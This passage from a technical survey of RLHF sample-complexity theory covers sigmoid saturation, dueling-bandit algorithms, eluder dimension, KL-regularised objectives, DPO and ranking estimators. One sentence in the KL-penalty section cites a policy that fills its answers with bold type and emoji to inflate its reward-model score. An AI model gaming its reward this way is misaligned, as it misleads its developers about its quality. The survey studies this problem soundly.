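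Measuring preference regret does not remove the factor by itself. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the same measure but assume linear rewards instead of linear win probabilities. Their algorithm, DEPO, adds an allowance for uncertainty to each estimated reward gap before applying the sigmoid, so that poorly covered pairs look more promising. The allowance has to cover the error in the gap itself, so its theoretical size is proportional to κ. If gaps can reach 10, the allowance is 22,000 times a term that doesn't depend on the slope, even though a win probability cannot be off by more than 1. In practice, DEPO replaces this multiplier with one estimated from past comparisons.

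## Do the results hold for general reward functions?

SE-POPO's guarantee assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features. Developers train all the layers of a neural network, so a more useful guarantee would cover any class of reward functions and include a measure of how hard the class is to learn. Two papers from September 2026 prove such guarantees for learners that choose both responses in every comparison. In both guarantees, κ multiplies only a term that hardly grows with the number of comparisons, but that term can be very large.

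### Dueling bandits

A dueling bandit is a learner that picks two responses in each of T rounds and sees which one wins. In the contextual version, a new prompt arrives each round. If a* is the best response, r* is the true reward, and the learner picks a and b, its regret for the round is

ρ = [r*(a*) − r*(a)] + [r*(a*) − r*(b)]

The learner pays for both responses, so a perfect a does not excuse a poor b.

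For linear rewards, the first bounds on the total regret were of order κd√T. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, attribute one to Aadirupa Saha (2021) and another to Viktor Bengs, Saha and Eyke Hüllermeier (2022). Saha's algorithm keeps a set of responses that could still be the best and compares the two whose reward gap is most uncertain. The later algorithm picks the response with the highest estimated reward, then an opponent that has a high estimated reward and an uncertain gap from the first. Both measure uncertainty with the unweighted data covariance, which gives a label the same weight whether the two rewards differ by 10 or are equal, so their confidence widths need a factor of κ. With 10 weights and gaps of up to 10, it takes about 120 million rounds for κd√T to fall below the largest possible regret.

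Xuheng Li, Heyang Zhao and Quanquan Gu proved in 2024 that every method has a regret of at least order d√T on some problem, so the only open question was whether the factor of κ was necessary. For linear rewards, Di, He and Gu (2025) removed κ from the leading term by weighting each comparison by the sigmoid's slope there, as Faury and colleagues had done for logistic bandits. But Di, He and Gu's method builds a matrix from the feature vectors, and a general reward class has no feature vectors.

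### What the eluder dimension counts

For a fixed dataset, Zhan and colleagues measured a reward class by the logarithm of its size. That measure is not enough for a learner that gathers its own data. Suppose there are 1,000 responses and 1,000 hypotheses, and under each hypothesis a different response is good and all the others are equally poor. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, but the learner may have to try nearly every response to find the good one.

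The eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013, captures this difficulty. For preference data, define the excess loss of a candidate reward on a pair as its expected logistic loss minus that of the true reward. This is the KL divergence from earlier, equal to half the squared gap error times the sigmoid's slope somewhere between the true and fitted gaps. A sequence of pairs is a run of surprises at threshold ε if, for each pair in it, some candidate has

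- a total excess loss of at most ε on all the earlier pairs, and
- an excess loss of more than ε on this pair.

The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest run at any threshold of ε or more. It is about 1,000 in the example.

The dimension limits how often a learner can have a large excess loss. If the candidate it uses in each round has a total excess loss of at most β over the earlier rounds, then the number of rounds in which the current candidate's excess loss exceeds ε is at most (β/ε + 1) times the dimension, plus 1.

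### Linear rewards can have an exponential dimension

A linear function of d features has only d unknown weights, so we might expect about d surprises, up to logarithms. *Eluder dimension* shows that this fails once the linear function passes through a sigmoid. Its Theorem 2 considers vectors of norm at most 1 and weights of norm at most B. If there are more features than B, the lower bound on the dimension approaches

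((d − 1)/(4B)) · e^(B/40)

for large B. (The paper's corollary has a much weaker exponent, B/4300, because it also covers norms as small as 4.) This proves that the growth is exponential, but the bound exceeds the number of features only when B is above about 290, so it says little about realistic rewards.

A different arrangement shows the effect at smaller gaps. In eight dimensions there are 240 unit vectors x₁, ..., x₂₄₀, any two of which are at least 60 degrees apart. Response a_j has features (1, x_j)/√2, and a strong response c has all features equal to zero. Under the true reward, every a_j is 10 units worse than c. Candidate i instead gives a_j the reward 10(x_i·x_j − 1), so a_i ties with c and every other a_j is at least 5 units worse than c. All these rewards are linear in the nine features.

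Candidate i has a total excess loss of 0.37 if annotators compare c once with each of the 239 responses other than a_i, but an excess loss of 0.69 on a single comparison of a_i with c. The 240 comparisons with c are therefore a run of surprises in any order. The same construction in 24 dimensions has 196,560 vectors, so 25 features allow 196,560 surprises when the responses are 18 units worse than c.

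These comparisons reveal so little because c is too strong. The 240 vectors include eight pairs of opposite vectors, with each pair perpendicular to the others. Comparing the two responses in each of these pairs ten times, 80 comparisons in all, would almost certainly show which a_i ties with c, if any does. This is because the reward gaps in these pairs under candidate i are 0, 10 or 20 in size, and their pattern identifies i.

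A regret bound that uses the global eluder dimension must cover the worst run of surprises, including runs like this one. Its leading term can therefore have an exponential factor even if the proof never divides by the minimum slope.

### Two good responses are nearly tied

Both of the new algorithms avoid this through the same fact about regret. By the triangle inequality,

|r*(a) − r*(b)| ≤ [r*(a*) − r*(a)] + [r*(a*) − r*(b)] = ρ

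When both responses are nearly optimal, their gap is close to zero, so the sigmoid's slope is close to its maximum of 1/4. The slope is at least 0.197 in a round with a regret of 1 and at least 0.249 in a round with a regret of 0.1, however large κ is.

The regret of one response alone gives no such guarantee. If a is the best response and b is 10 units worse, a has zero regret, but the comparison is saturated. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue for controlling the regret of both responses, even when only the first one matters. A learner that improves both responses gets more informative labels over time.

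### SI-CDB: a greedy choice and an optimistic opponent

Zhang and colleagues propose an algorithm, SI-CDB, for any class of reward functions with values between −B and B, so R = 2B. Each round has four steps.

1. Fit the MLE r₁ to all past labels, and let a be the response with the highest r₁.
2. Keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within β of the maximum, where β is of order B·log N and N measures the size of the class.
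3. Choose the opponent b together with a reward function r₂ from this set, so as to maximise r₁(b) + 2·[(r₂(b) − r₂(a)) − (r₁(b) − r₁(a))].
4. Have an annotator compare a with b.

The first part of the score in step 3 favours opponents that look good, and the second favours opponents that might be better relative to a than the current estimate suggests. For linear rewards, this rule is close to that of Bengs and colleagues, except that it weights each past comparison by its slope.

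The coefficients make the unknown best response drop out of the analysis. With high probability, the true reward r* is in the set, so a* and r* were a possible choice in step 3 and cannot have a higher score than b and r₂. Write Δ*, Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the gap between a and b under r*, r₁ and r₂. Rearranging the inequality between the two scores gives

ρ ≤ r₁(a*) − r₁(b) + Δ* − 2Δ₂

Since a has the highest r₁, we can replace r₁(a*) with r₁(a), which leaves

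ρ ≤ Δ₁ + Δ* − 2Δ₂ ≤ |Δ₁ − Δ*| + 2|Δ₂ − Δ*|

The regret is now at most a sum of errors on the pair that the annotator actually saw.

The analysis then picks a threshold u and splits the rounds. If both gap errors are at most u, the regret is at most 3u, and every true or fitted gap is at most 4u. The slope is at least σ'(4u), so converting excess loss into gap error involves no κ. In the other rounds the slope could be as small as 1/κ, but the excess loss is still more than u²/(2κ), and the eluder dimension limits how often this can happen. Each of these rounds costs at most 4B. With D for the dimension, restricted to suitable thresholds, the total regret is at most of order

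sqrt(T·β·D/σ'(4u)) + B·β·κ·D/u²

up to logarithms. The algorithm never uses u, so the bound holds for whichever u makes it smallest. For linear rewards, Zhang and colleagues take u² = 1/κ and obtain

d·sqrt(BT) + d²B²κ²

The first term has no exponential factor. The second term contains κ², the square of the quantity the paper is meant to avoid, but grows only logarithmically with T.

SI-CDB must solve two optimisation problems over the whole reward class in every round. The paper describes gradient-based approximations but reports no experiments, and its guarantee assumes exact solutions.

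### GINOP: choosing both responses together

Ben Yahmed and colleagues treat the two responses symmetrically. Their algorithm, GINOP, works with one fixed set of responses, not with changing prompts. It fits the MLE r̂ and keeps a set of plausible rewards like that of SI-CDB. For any pair, let ω(a, b) be the largest disagreement about the gap between two rewards in this set. GINOP picks the pair that maximises

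r̂(a) + r̂(b) + ω(a, b)

Comparing a response with itself gives ω = 0, so the bonus favours pairs of different responses.

The chosen pair scores at least as high as the same pair with either response replaced by a*. Adding these two inequalities gives ρ ≤ 2ω(a, b), so regret is again at most a constant times the uncertainty about the pair the annotator sees.

The next step uses the fact that the gap is at most ρ. The slope can't change quickly, so the slope at the chosen pair is at least 1/4 − ρ/4. Taking square roots and multiplying by 2ω gives

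ω ≤ 2·sqrt(slope)·ω + sqrt(ρ)·ω

Summed over rounds, the first part is the slope-weighted uncertainty, which for linear rewards is of order d√T. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the second part is at most the square root of the total regret times the square root of the sum of ω². That sum can be as large as κd³, so

regret ≤ d√T + sqrt(κd³ · regret)

up to constants and logarithms. Solving this inequality gives a regret of order d√T + κd³.

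For general rewards, GINOP's analysis replaces d with a new eluder dimension. The condition on past pairs is the same, but a new pair counts as a surprise only if its squared gap error times the slope at the true gap exceeds the threshold. The run of 240 surprises disappears under this definition. Candidate i is wrong about the gap between a_i and c by 10, but the slope there is 0.000045, so the squared error times the slope is only 0.0045. For linear rewards, the new dimension is of order d, up to logarithms and a factor that grows linearly with the reward bound.

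SI-CDB and GINOP show that the leading term doesn't need a factor of √κ when the loss is measured in reward, at least for a learner that may compare any two responses and whose losses are averaged over rounds. This question was still open for active labelling, and Li and colleagues and Das and colleagues had believed the factor was unavoidable. The results don't cover the setting of Das and colleagues, who judge a policy by its worst prompt.

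Ben Yahmed and colleagues tested GINOP for 2,000 rounds on 30 responses with ten features, where it had lower regret than three earlier algorithms, including those of Saha and of Bengs and colleagues. This doesn't follow from the theorem, because with d = 10 the term κd³ is larger than any possible regret after 2,000 rounds, whatever the reward range. GINOP seems to do much better than its guarantee. In a second test, with a kernel-based reward class, an algorithm that removes κ by working in phases did about as well as GINOP.

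### A dispute about localisation

The two papers disagree about whether the localised eluder dimension, the tool behind SI-CDB, works. It comes from *Eluder dimension*, whose original version counted surprises only among reward functions within one unit of the truth on every possible action. Among those functions, the dimension of a linear reward passed through a sigmoid is of order d, with no κ. The bound then added a separate count of the rounds in which the learner chose a function outside this set.

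Ben Yahmed and colleagues found that the paper had bounded a different count, the number of rounds in which the function was off by more than one unit on the action the learner played. They argue that the correct count can be proportional to T, which makes the regret bound "vacuous" for generalized linear models, including this one.

A small example supports them. Suppose every plausible reward puts one action at least 5 units below the best. An optimistic learner never plays that action, so the learner's estimate of its reward can be off by more than one unit in every round. The correct count of such rounds is then T, the total number of rounds, even though the learner may be choosing the best action each time.

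The objection applies only to the original version. The revised paper thanks Marc Abeille, one of GINOP's authors, for pointing out "a serious error". It now localises by threshold, counting only runs of surprises whose threshold lies below some upper limit, and splits the rounds by the excess loss on the action played. Actions that the learner never plays no longer matter. (The main text still states the old theorem, while the appendix proves the corrected one.)

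For linear rewards, the corrected dimension is of order d·log(1 + B²/ε) if the upper limit is 1/(4κ). For any surprise, we can move its candidate towards the truth until its excess loss on the new pair equals the threshold. The excess loss is convex, so this can only lower the losses on earlier pairs. Every loss is now at most 1/(4κ), so every gap error is at most about 0.7. By self-concordance, the slopes at the true and fitted gaps then differ by only a constant factor, and the usual argument for linear functions applies. The limit excludes the run of 240 surprises, which needs a threshold of at least 0.37.

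Zhang and colleagues use the corrected definition and look only at errors on the pair the annotator saw, so the criticism doesn't affect SI-CDB.

The corrected proof also suggests a way to improve their bound. They split rounds by gap error, and to keep the losses in the good rounds below 1/(4κ) they need a small threshold, u² = 1/κ. A bad round is then guaranteed an excess loss of only 1/(2κ²), which is why their bound contains κ². If we instead split the rounds by excess loss, at 1/(4κ), the gap errors in the good rounds are still at most about 0.7, so the regret is at most 2.2 and every relevant slope is above 0.05. The number of bad rounds is now proportional to κ, so the lower-order term falls from d²B²κ² to d²B²κ, up to logarithms, with no change to the algorithm.

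### What the exponential term costs

A lower-order term matters little once the leading term exceeds it. The table gives the number of rounds this takes for ten weights, ignoring constants and logarithms. For R = 4, κ is 57 and B is 2. For R = 10, κ is 22,000 and B is 5.

| Bound on the regret | Leading term overtakes at R = 4 | At R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SI-CDB as published, d·sqrt(BT) + d²B²κ² | 8.2 billion rounds | 2.9 × 10²¹ |
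| SI-CDB with rounds split by loss, d·sqrt(BT) + d²B²κ | 2.6 million | 6.1 trillion |
| GINOP, d√T + κd³ | 32 million | 4.9 trillion |

GINOP's formula omits powers of the reward bound, so its entries are too low. Even so, only one entry is close to the 1.7 million comparisons from the public arena that Sun and colleagues cite, and a gap of 4 is modest.

The new bounds can still improve on the old ones much earlier. However large the rewards are, GINOP's bound is smaller than κd√T once T exceeds d⁴, which is 10,000 rounds for ten weights. At R = 10, SI-CDB's bound becomes smaller than κd√T after 30 trillion rounds with the published analysis, and after about 60,000 with rounds split by loss.

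The cost is easier to see as a number of comparisons. A learner can stop after T rounds and use its choice from a random round, whose expected loss is the regret divided by T. Under GINOP's bound, bringing this loss down to ε takes about

d²/ε² + κd³/ε

comparisons. For ten weights and ε = 0.5, the first part is 400. The second is 113,000 at R = 4 and 44 million at R = 10. The supposedly lower-order part is the larger one unless ε is below 1/(κd), which is 0.0018 at R = 4 and 0.0000045 at R = 10. At any accuracy a developer is likely to want, the guarantee therefore still grows exponentially with R. The improvement over the older bound is large all the same, since κd√T would require 194 billion comparisons at R = 10.

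Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as learning from observed rewards. This is true of the leading term, but their theorem does not establish it for datasets of realistic size unless the rewards are small.

### Is the exponential term necessary?

Neither paper proves that an additive dependence on κ is necessary. Both cite a lower bound of order d√T, but it concerns only the leading term. *Eluder dimension* describes the additive dependence as expected, because every algorithm for these models that keeps κ out of the leading term has one. This evidence covers only known algorithms, for learners that try one action at a time.

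The term is unnecessary in one simple case. Suppose there is a single prompt with K responses, each with its own score, so that d = K. The learner compares the remaining responses with each other equally often, and drops a response once another has beaten it significantly more than half the time. The best response wins at least half its comparisons against any other, so with high probability the learner never drops it. A response that scores at least one unit lower loses to the best at least 73% of the time, so the learner drops it after order log(KT) comparisons between the two.

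Removing all such responses takes at most order K²·log(KT) rounds, each of which adds at most 2R to the regret. After that, no gap exceeds 1, so every slope is at least 0.197, and the remaining regret is of order K√T, up to logarithmic factors. The total regret is about K√T + K²R, with no exponential factor.

This argument needs enough rounds to compare every pair of responses. It doesn't help when thousands of responses share a few features, or when each prompt appears only once. Whether an exponential lower-order term is necessary for linear rewards in those cases remains open.

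### Comparison with a purely polynomial bound

SE-POPO's bound, d·R⁷·log N/ε², has no exponential term. For a class with d weights, log N is roughly d. The next table compares this bound with GINOP's for d = 10 and ε = 0.5, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| R | SE-POPO, d²R⁷/ε² | GINOP, d²/ε² + κd³/ε |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.6 million | 114,000 |
| 10 | 4 billion | 44 million |
| 20 | 510 billion | 970 billion |

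SE-POPO's polynomial bound becomes smaller than GINOP's at about R = 19. For a smaller ε, this happens at a larger R, because R⁷ multiplies 1/ε² in SE-POPO's bound, while κ multiplies only 1/ε in GINOP's.

The comparison also makes SE-POPO look better than it is, because its d is the number of features in which win probabilities are linear, whereas GINOP's d is the number of features in which the reward is linear. If only the reward is linear, SE-POPO's proof requires replacing d with an eluder dimension for win probabilities.

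That dimension can be exponential too. The example with 25 features allows 196,560 surprises, measured by squared errors in win probability, when the responses are 10 units worse than c. The problem could affect the algorithm as well as the proof. Suppose c is the opponent in SE-POPO's first stage and one of the other responses might be slightly better than c. A learner that is optimistic about win probabilities could try the responses one at a time, because each loss to c reveals almost nothing about the others. SE-POPO's polynomial guarantee therefore doesn't extend to linear rewards with the same d, and the dimension may reintroduce the exponential factor.

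## What happens when the policy is kept close to a reference model?

Most of the guarantees so far concern only a policy's reward. Developers of language models usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, because a policy tuned hard on a fitted reward starts to exploit its errors. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, give the example of a policy that fills its answers with bold type and emoji to get a higher score from the reward model. With the penalty, small errors in the reward do less harm, which permits faster rates. The penalty also introduces a second exponential factor, unrelated to the slope of the sigmoid.

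### The objective and its solution

Let π_ref be the reference policy, usually the model after fine-tuning on example answers, and let β > 0 be the strength of the penalty. The objective is

J(π) = average of r(s, a) under π − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where the KL divergence is the average of log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) over the responses that π writes. For each prompt, the best policy is

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s)·e^(r(s, a)/β)/Z(s)

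with Z(s) chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Every extra β of reward multiplies a response's odds against the others by e. Several papers write η for 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty.

Taking logarithms gives r(s, a) = β·log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + β·log Z(s). If we put this back into the objective, most terms cancel and leave

J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*)

So the suboptimality of any policy, measured with the penalty included, is exactly β times its divergence from the best one.

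### DPO puts the policy inside the sigmoid

DPO is based on the same expression for r(s, a). The term β·log Z(s) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward gap, leaving β times the difference between the two log ratios. DPO uses this expression as its fitted gap, with the policy being trained in place of π*. It therefore fits a reward model by maximum likelihood, with the reward expressed as a scaled log-probability ratio. If the policies available to DPO are exactly the best policies for some class of rewards, then fitting a reward from that class and maximising J exactly produces the same policy as DPO from the same comparisons. Any difference in sample complexity must come from a mismatch between the policy and reward classes, imperfect optimisation, or the choice of comparisons.

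The minimum slope now depends on the largest scaled log-ratio difference that the policy class allows. If every policy in the class is optimal for some reward with range R, this difference is at most R and κ is unchanged. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* uses policies proportional to π_ref·e^(θ·φ), with features of norm at most 1 and θ of norm at most S. The difference is then at most 2βS, and κ is roughly e^(2βS).

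A neural network has no such built-in limit, so modest changes per token can saturate the loss. If training makes each token (word fragment) of a 500-token response 20% more likely while the other response stays the same, the log ratio rises by 500·log 1.2, or about 91. At β = 0.1, the fitted gap rises by 9.1. If the gap started at zero, the sigmoid's slope is now about 0.0001.

In DPO, the penalty doesn't prevent the divergence seen earlier with unanimous labels. If each pair has one label and the policy can set every probability freely, the loss keeps falling as the losing response's probability goes to zero, for any β. The divergence is easier to control with a separate reward model, because clipping the reward to a range R limits how far the policy can move from the reference model.

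### A second exponential factor

For rewards with range R, the best policy writes a response at most e^(R/β) times as often as the reference does, so a response that the best policy writes often can't be too rare under the reference. This factor is different from κ, which measures how little information a label carries when the sigmoid is saturated. The two are easy to confuse because both are exponential in R and some papers' bounds contain both.

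| R | κ | e^(R/β) at β = 0.1 | e^(R/β) at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 22,000 | 485 million |
| 2 | 9.5 | 485 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 5 | 150 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

Such values of β are normal. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the standard range.

An example with two responses shows where the second factor comes from. The usual response has reward ½. The rare one has reward 0 or 1, and the reference model produces it with probability e^(−1/(4β)), which is 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.025. If its reward is 1, the best policy produces it more than 99.99% of the time and scores 0.25 higher than the reference model after subtracting the penalty. If its reward is 0, the best policy almost never produces it.

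A learner that draws both responses from the reference model needs about 11,000 comparisons on average to see a pair containing one of each. Until then it has no evidence about which case it is in, and any policy it picks loses at least 0.17 in one of them. Halving β raises the average number of comparisons needed to 243 million.

A better treatment of the sigmoid cannot shorten this wait. The reward gap is only ½, so the sigmoid's slope is 0.235, close to its maximum, and a majority vote over about 45 direct comparisons would identify the better response 95% of the time. Annotators who never made mistakes wouldn't shorten the wait either, because the learner has no relevant comparisons to show them.

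Xie and colleagues' lower bound for online DPO and a 2025 bound by Dylan Foster and colleagues both use skewed examples of this kind. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* describes both bounds as applying to any learner that starts from the reference, online or offline, but Xie and colleagues' proposition covers only the online, iterative and offline versions of DPO. A learner that deliberately generates the rare response, as XPO's bonus encourages, needs only a few dozen labels here.

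The factor e^(R/β) is also a worst case. If the reference produces the best response once in 100 attempts, no policy can produce it more than 100 times as often. Zhao and colleagues point to evidence that real reference models cover good responses fairly well: taking the best of several samples is competitive with well-tuned reinforcement learning on open-ended chat, and models can solve most maths problems given several attempts.

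### Why the penalty permits faster rates

Without a penalty, the best policy always picks the response with the highest reward, so a small error can switch it to a different response. The loss can then be as large as the error. With a penalty, the best policy changes smoothly with the reward. The objective is flat around its maximum, so a small change in the policy costs only a second-order amount. For small errors, the identity above gives

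J(π*) − J(π̂) ≈ (variance of r̂ − r* over the responses π̂ writes)/(2β)

Suppose the reference model produces two responses with equal probability, their true reward gap is 0.2, and β = 0.5. Estimating the gap as 0.4 gives a loss of 0.0090, and estimating it as 0.3 gives a loss of 0.0023, so halving the error cuts the loss by nearly three quarters. If the squared error in the gap shrinks like 1/n, the loss does too, whereas earlier bounds gave a rate of 1/√n.

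Zhao and colleagues were the first to prove this rate for RLHF with the penalty. For rewards with a constant range, their two-stage method reaches a suboptimality of ε with about

max(D²/β², 1/(βε))·log N

comparisons, where D measures how well the reference covers other policies and N the size of the reward class. They also prove that learning from numerical ratings takes at least order log N/(βε) samples when ε is small. The improvement over 1/ε² begins only at ε < β, and the first term delays it further. With β = 0.05 and D = 10, the second term is the larger one only when ε is below 0.0005.

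The fast rate applies to the objective that includes the penalty. To bound the loss in plain reward, let p be the probability with which the reference writes the best response. Always writing that response costs a penalty of β·log(1/p), so

loss in reward ≤ (J(π*) − J(π̂)) + β·log(1/p)

This inequality guarantees a small loss in reward only if β shrinks along with ε. Substituting β = ε/log(1/p) into 1/(βε) gives log(1/p)/ε², which is the old rate, so the result doesn't conflict with the earlier lower bounds of order 1/√n. A fast rate still depends on κ, because it multiplies the squared gap error by 1/β, and that error includes κ.

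### Which exponential is in the greedy bounds?

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows that fast rates are possible without optimism or pessimism. Its online algorithm fits a reward model by maximum likelihood, then draws one response from the best policy for that reward model and the other from the reference. With rewards between 0 and 1, every policy the algorithm can produce gives each response at least e^(−1/β) times its probability under the reference, so the algorithm never stops exploring completely. Its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T.

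For a fixed dataset drawn from the reference, the paper's guarantee requires

n ≥ (6/β)·e^(2/β + 1)·log(N/δ)/ε

With 1,000 candidate rewards, a 5% chance of failure and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 12,000 comparisons at β = 1 and 7.8 trillion at β = 0.1. The paper's simulations used β = 1, where greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimistic methods.

In September 2026, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension from the online bound. For the same algorithm and the same range of rewards, they bound the regret by order

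(1/β)·e^(2/β)·log T·log(NT/δ)

Their proof shows where each factor comes from.

1. **Regret to reward error.** The loss in a round is at most 1/β times the mean squared gap error, averaged over responses from a policy that lies between the fitted one and the best one.
2. **Choices to reward error.** The MLE predicts past choices accurately, and dividing by the slope turns this into a bound on past gap errors. No gap exceeds 1, so the slope is at least 0.197. The proof uses a slightly looser value, and this step multiplies the squared error by about 30.
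3. **Past policies to the current one.** The data come from earlier policies, but the first step needs the error under a different policy. Any two policies that are best for rewards between 0 and 1 differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β) on each response.
4. **Summing over rounds.** The error in round t is of order 1/t, and these errors add up to log T.

The exponential enters at the third step, so it is a coverage factor. The sigmoid contributes only the constant of about 30, which is small because the paper assumes rewards between 0 and 1. For rewards with range R, the same proof would give a factor of κ²·e^(2R/β), or roughly e^(2R + 2R/β). At β = 0.05, the coverage term in that exponent (2R/β) is 20 times the sigmoid term (2R).

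Wang and colleagues also analyse BT-UCB, which changes only how the second response is chosen. The learner picks the response whose reward gap from the first is most uncertain, instead of sampling from the reference model. The regret is then about the smaller of D_e/β and √(D_e·T), up to logarithmic factors, where D_e is an eluder dimension. For linear rewards this dimension is of order d, because it measures errors in reward gaps rather than win probabilities. Choosing the second response this way removes e^(2/β) from the bound, but κ² would remain in a version for larger rewards.

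A small simulation with numerical rewards shows the same trade-off. With three prompts, three responses and 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than an optimistic method under strong and moderate penalties. The optimistic method did better when the penalty was weak enough.

### On-policy DPO

The third step above allows for the worst ratio between policies in every round, although later policies are probably close to one another. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* uses this closeness for on-policy DPO, a form of online DPO that retrains on only the latest batch of pairs.

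Let C(ρ) measure the worst coverage of the best policy by any policy whose parameters are within ρ of the best policy's. It equals 1 at ρ = 0 and is at most e^(2ρ). After a batch of n comparisons, the squared parameter error is at most of order C(ρ)/n, with further factors for the dimension and κ². A smaller error means better coverage in the next batch, which reduces the error again. The first batch needs at least order C(S) comparisons to start this process.

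A fixed dataset from the reference model doesn't improve in this way. The paper's lower bound on errors in the scores, described earlier, also has a version for policies. Once n is large, the divergence between the best policy and the learned one is at least of order C(S)/n in the worst case. This bound shrinks as 1/n, but poor coverage makes it larger by the factor C(S) however large n gets. For on-policy DPO, the corresponding term is about S²/n.

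If rewards stay bounded as S grows, offline learning needs at least on the order of C(S)/ε² comparisons to reach a parameter error of ε. On-policy DPO needs about S²/ε² or C(S)·log(S/ε) comparisons, whichever is larger. The table uses S = 10 and C(S) = e^S, which is about 22,000, and omits constants, dimension and other logarithms.

| Parameter error ε | Offline | On-policy DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 million | 100,000 |
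| 0.01 | 220 million | 1 million |

The paper calls this an exponential separation because log(1/ε) replaces 1/ε² as the multiplier of C(S). However, the total number of comparisons still grows like 1/ε² in both columns, and the exponential in S remains. If coverage worsens quickly with distance, the best schedule uses a large first batch, progressively smaller batches while coverage improves, and one large final batch for precision.

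If the developer can choose responses freely, the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on coverage. In a second algorithm from the same paper, half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed design that spreads its comparisons over all feature directions. Two rounds of about dS²/ε² comparisons are enough, although ε measures the error only in directions that the best policy uses. The design requires a separate calculation for every prompt, and annotators have to judge responses that the reference model might never generate.

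On-policy training also has to keep the original reference in the penalty. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference and fits the reward perfectly, then after k rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref·e^(k·r/β). This is equivalent to lowering the penalty coefficient from β to β/k, so the policy eventually produces only the highest-scoring response.

### A bound that is polynomial in the reward range

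Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that two common ways of choosing pairs can each fail for an exponentially long time, though for different reasons.

The first concerns VPO, an optimistic algorithm that samples both responses from the current policy and measures optimism against a fixed baseline. One response has reward 1, two have reward 0, and the reference model generates all three equally often. If the first comparison leaves out the good response, the algorithm can assign the maximum allowed reward, R, to the two bad responses and zero to the good one. Its next policy then generates the good response with probability below e^(−R/β), so it keeps comparing the two bad responses with each other. With probability at least 16%, this lasts for ½·e^(R/β) rounds. The learner's own policy causes this coverage problem,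 since the reference model covers every response well and the true rewards differ by at most 1.

The second failure is due to saturation. The learner always compares its response with one from the reference, as XPO does. The reference nearly always produces a response with reward 0, and the two good responses have rewards R and R − 2. Both win every comparison for a long time, so the learner gives them equal scores. If the reference produces each good response with probability 1/K, then with probability at least 1/64 the policy stays suboptimal for min(K, ½·e^R) rounds. Chen and colleagues had argued informally that a weak fixed opponent makes the number of samples needed grow exponentially with R, and this result proves it for one family of algorithms.

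Li and Yan avoid both failures by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and by measuring optimism against the current policy. Their regret bound is

(τ + K^β·T^((β+1)/(β+2))) · (a polynomial in R, log T and the number of responses)

K and τ describe how far the reference model departs from annotators' preferences. Whenever annotators prefer one response to another with odds of at least τ to 1, the reference must produce the preferred one at least 1/K times as often as the other. For given K and τ, the bound contains neither e^R nor e^(R/β). In the earlier example of a usual and a rare response, K is e^(1/(4β)), so K^β is about 1.3 for any β. In the extreme case where K = e^(R/β), however, K^β equals e^R, so the bound can again be exponential in R.

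The result covers a single prompt with a separate score for each response. With no penalty, the bound grows like √T, but the elimination argument from the previous section gives a smaller one. With a penalty, the exponent of T rises above ½, to 0.51 at β = 0.05 and 0.67 at β = 1. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential dependence always requires a slower rate of this kind. BT-UCB is a counterexample for the dependence on 1/β, because its regret for rewards between 0 and 1 is logarithmic in T and has no factor of e^(1/β). This result does not settle whether a learner can have logarithmic regret without an exponential factor in R.

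## What changes when people rank several answers or compare whole trajectories?

Annotators can rank several responses at once, as InstructGPT's labellers did, or compare two long sequences of actions. Rankings help with saturation because responses that are far apart in reward often have others between them. Long sequences make saturation worse because small differences in reward add up over many steps.

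### Rankings as a series of choices

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking of K responses as K − 1 choices. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Each time, the probability of picking response a is

e^(r(s, a)) / (sum of e^(r(s, b)) over all remaining responses b, including a)

and the probability of the whole ranking is the product of these. With K = 2 this is the Bradley-Terry model. For larger K, the chance that a ranks above b is still σ(r(s, a) − r(s, b)), whatever the other responses are.

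Zhu and colleagues analyse two estimators. The full-likelihood estimator is the θ that makes the complete rankings most probable. The split estimator, which InstructGPT used, breaks each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fits the ordinary logistic loss as if each pair were a separate comparison. For n rankings, with Σ averaged over all pairs and λ = 0, they bound the root-mean-square gap error as follows.

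| Estimator | Bound on the error | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Full likelihood | C·(K²/γ)·sqrt((d + log(1/δ))/n) | e^(−4LB) |
| Split into pairs | C·(1/γ)·sqrt((d + log(1/δ))/n) | σ'(2LB) |

The number of rankings needed for a given error grows with the square of the factor in front of the square root. For four responses and a largest reward gap of 5, that squared factor is 124 billion for the full likelihood and 22,600 for the split estimator.

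Zhu and colleagues think that their dependence on K is loose, and that the full likelihood looks worse only because of the analysis. The exponent 4LB is also loose, because their proof bounds each pair's weight in the Hessian separately. This weight is the product of the two responses' chances of being picked. If both responses score far below the rest, each chance is about e^(−2LB), so the product is about e^(−4LB).

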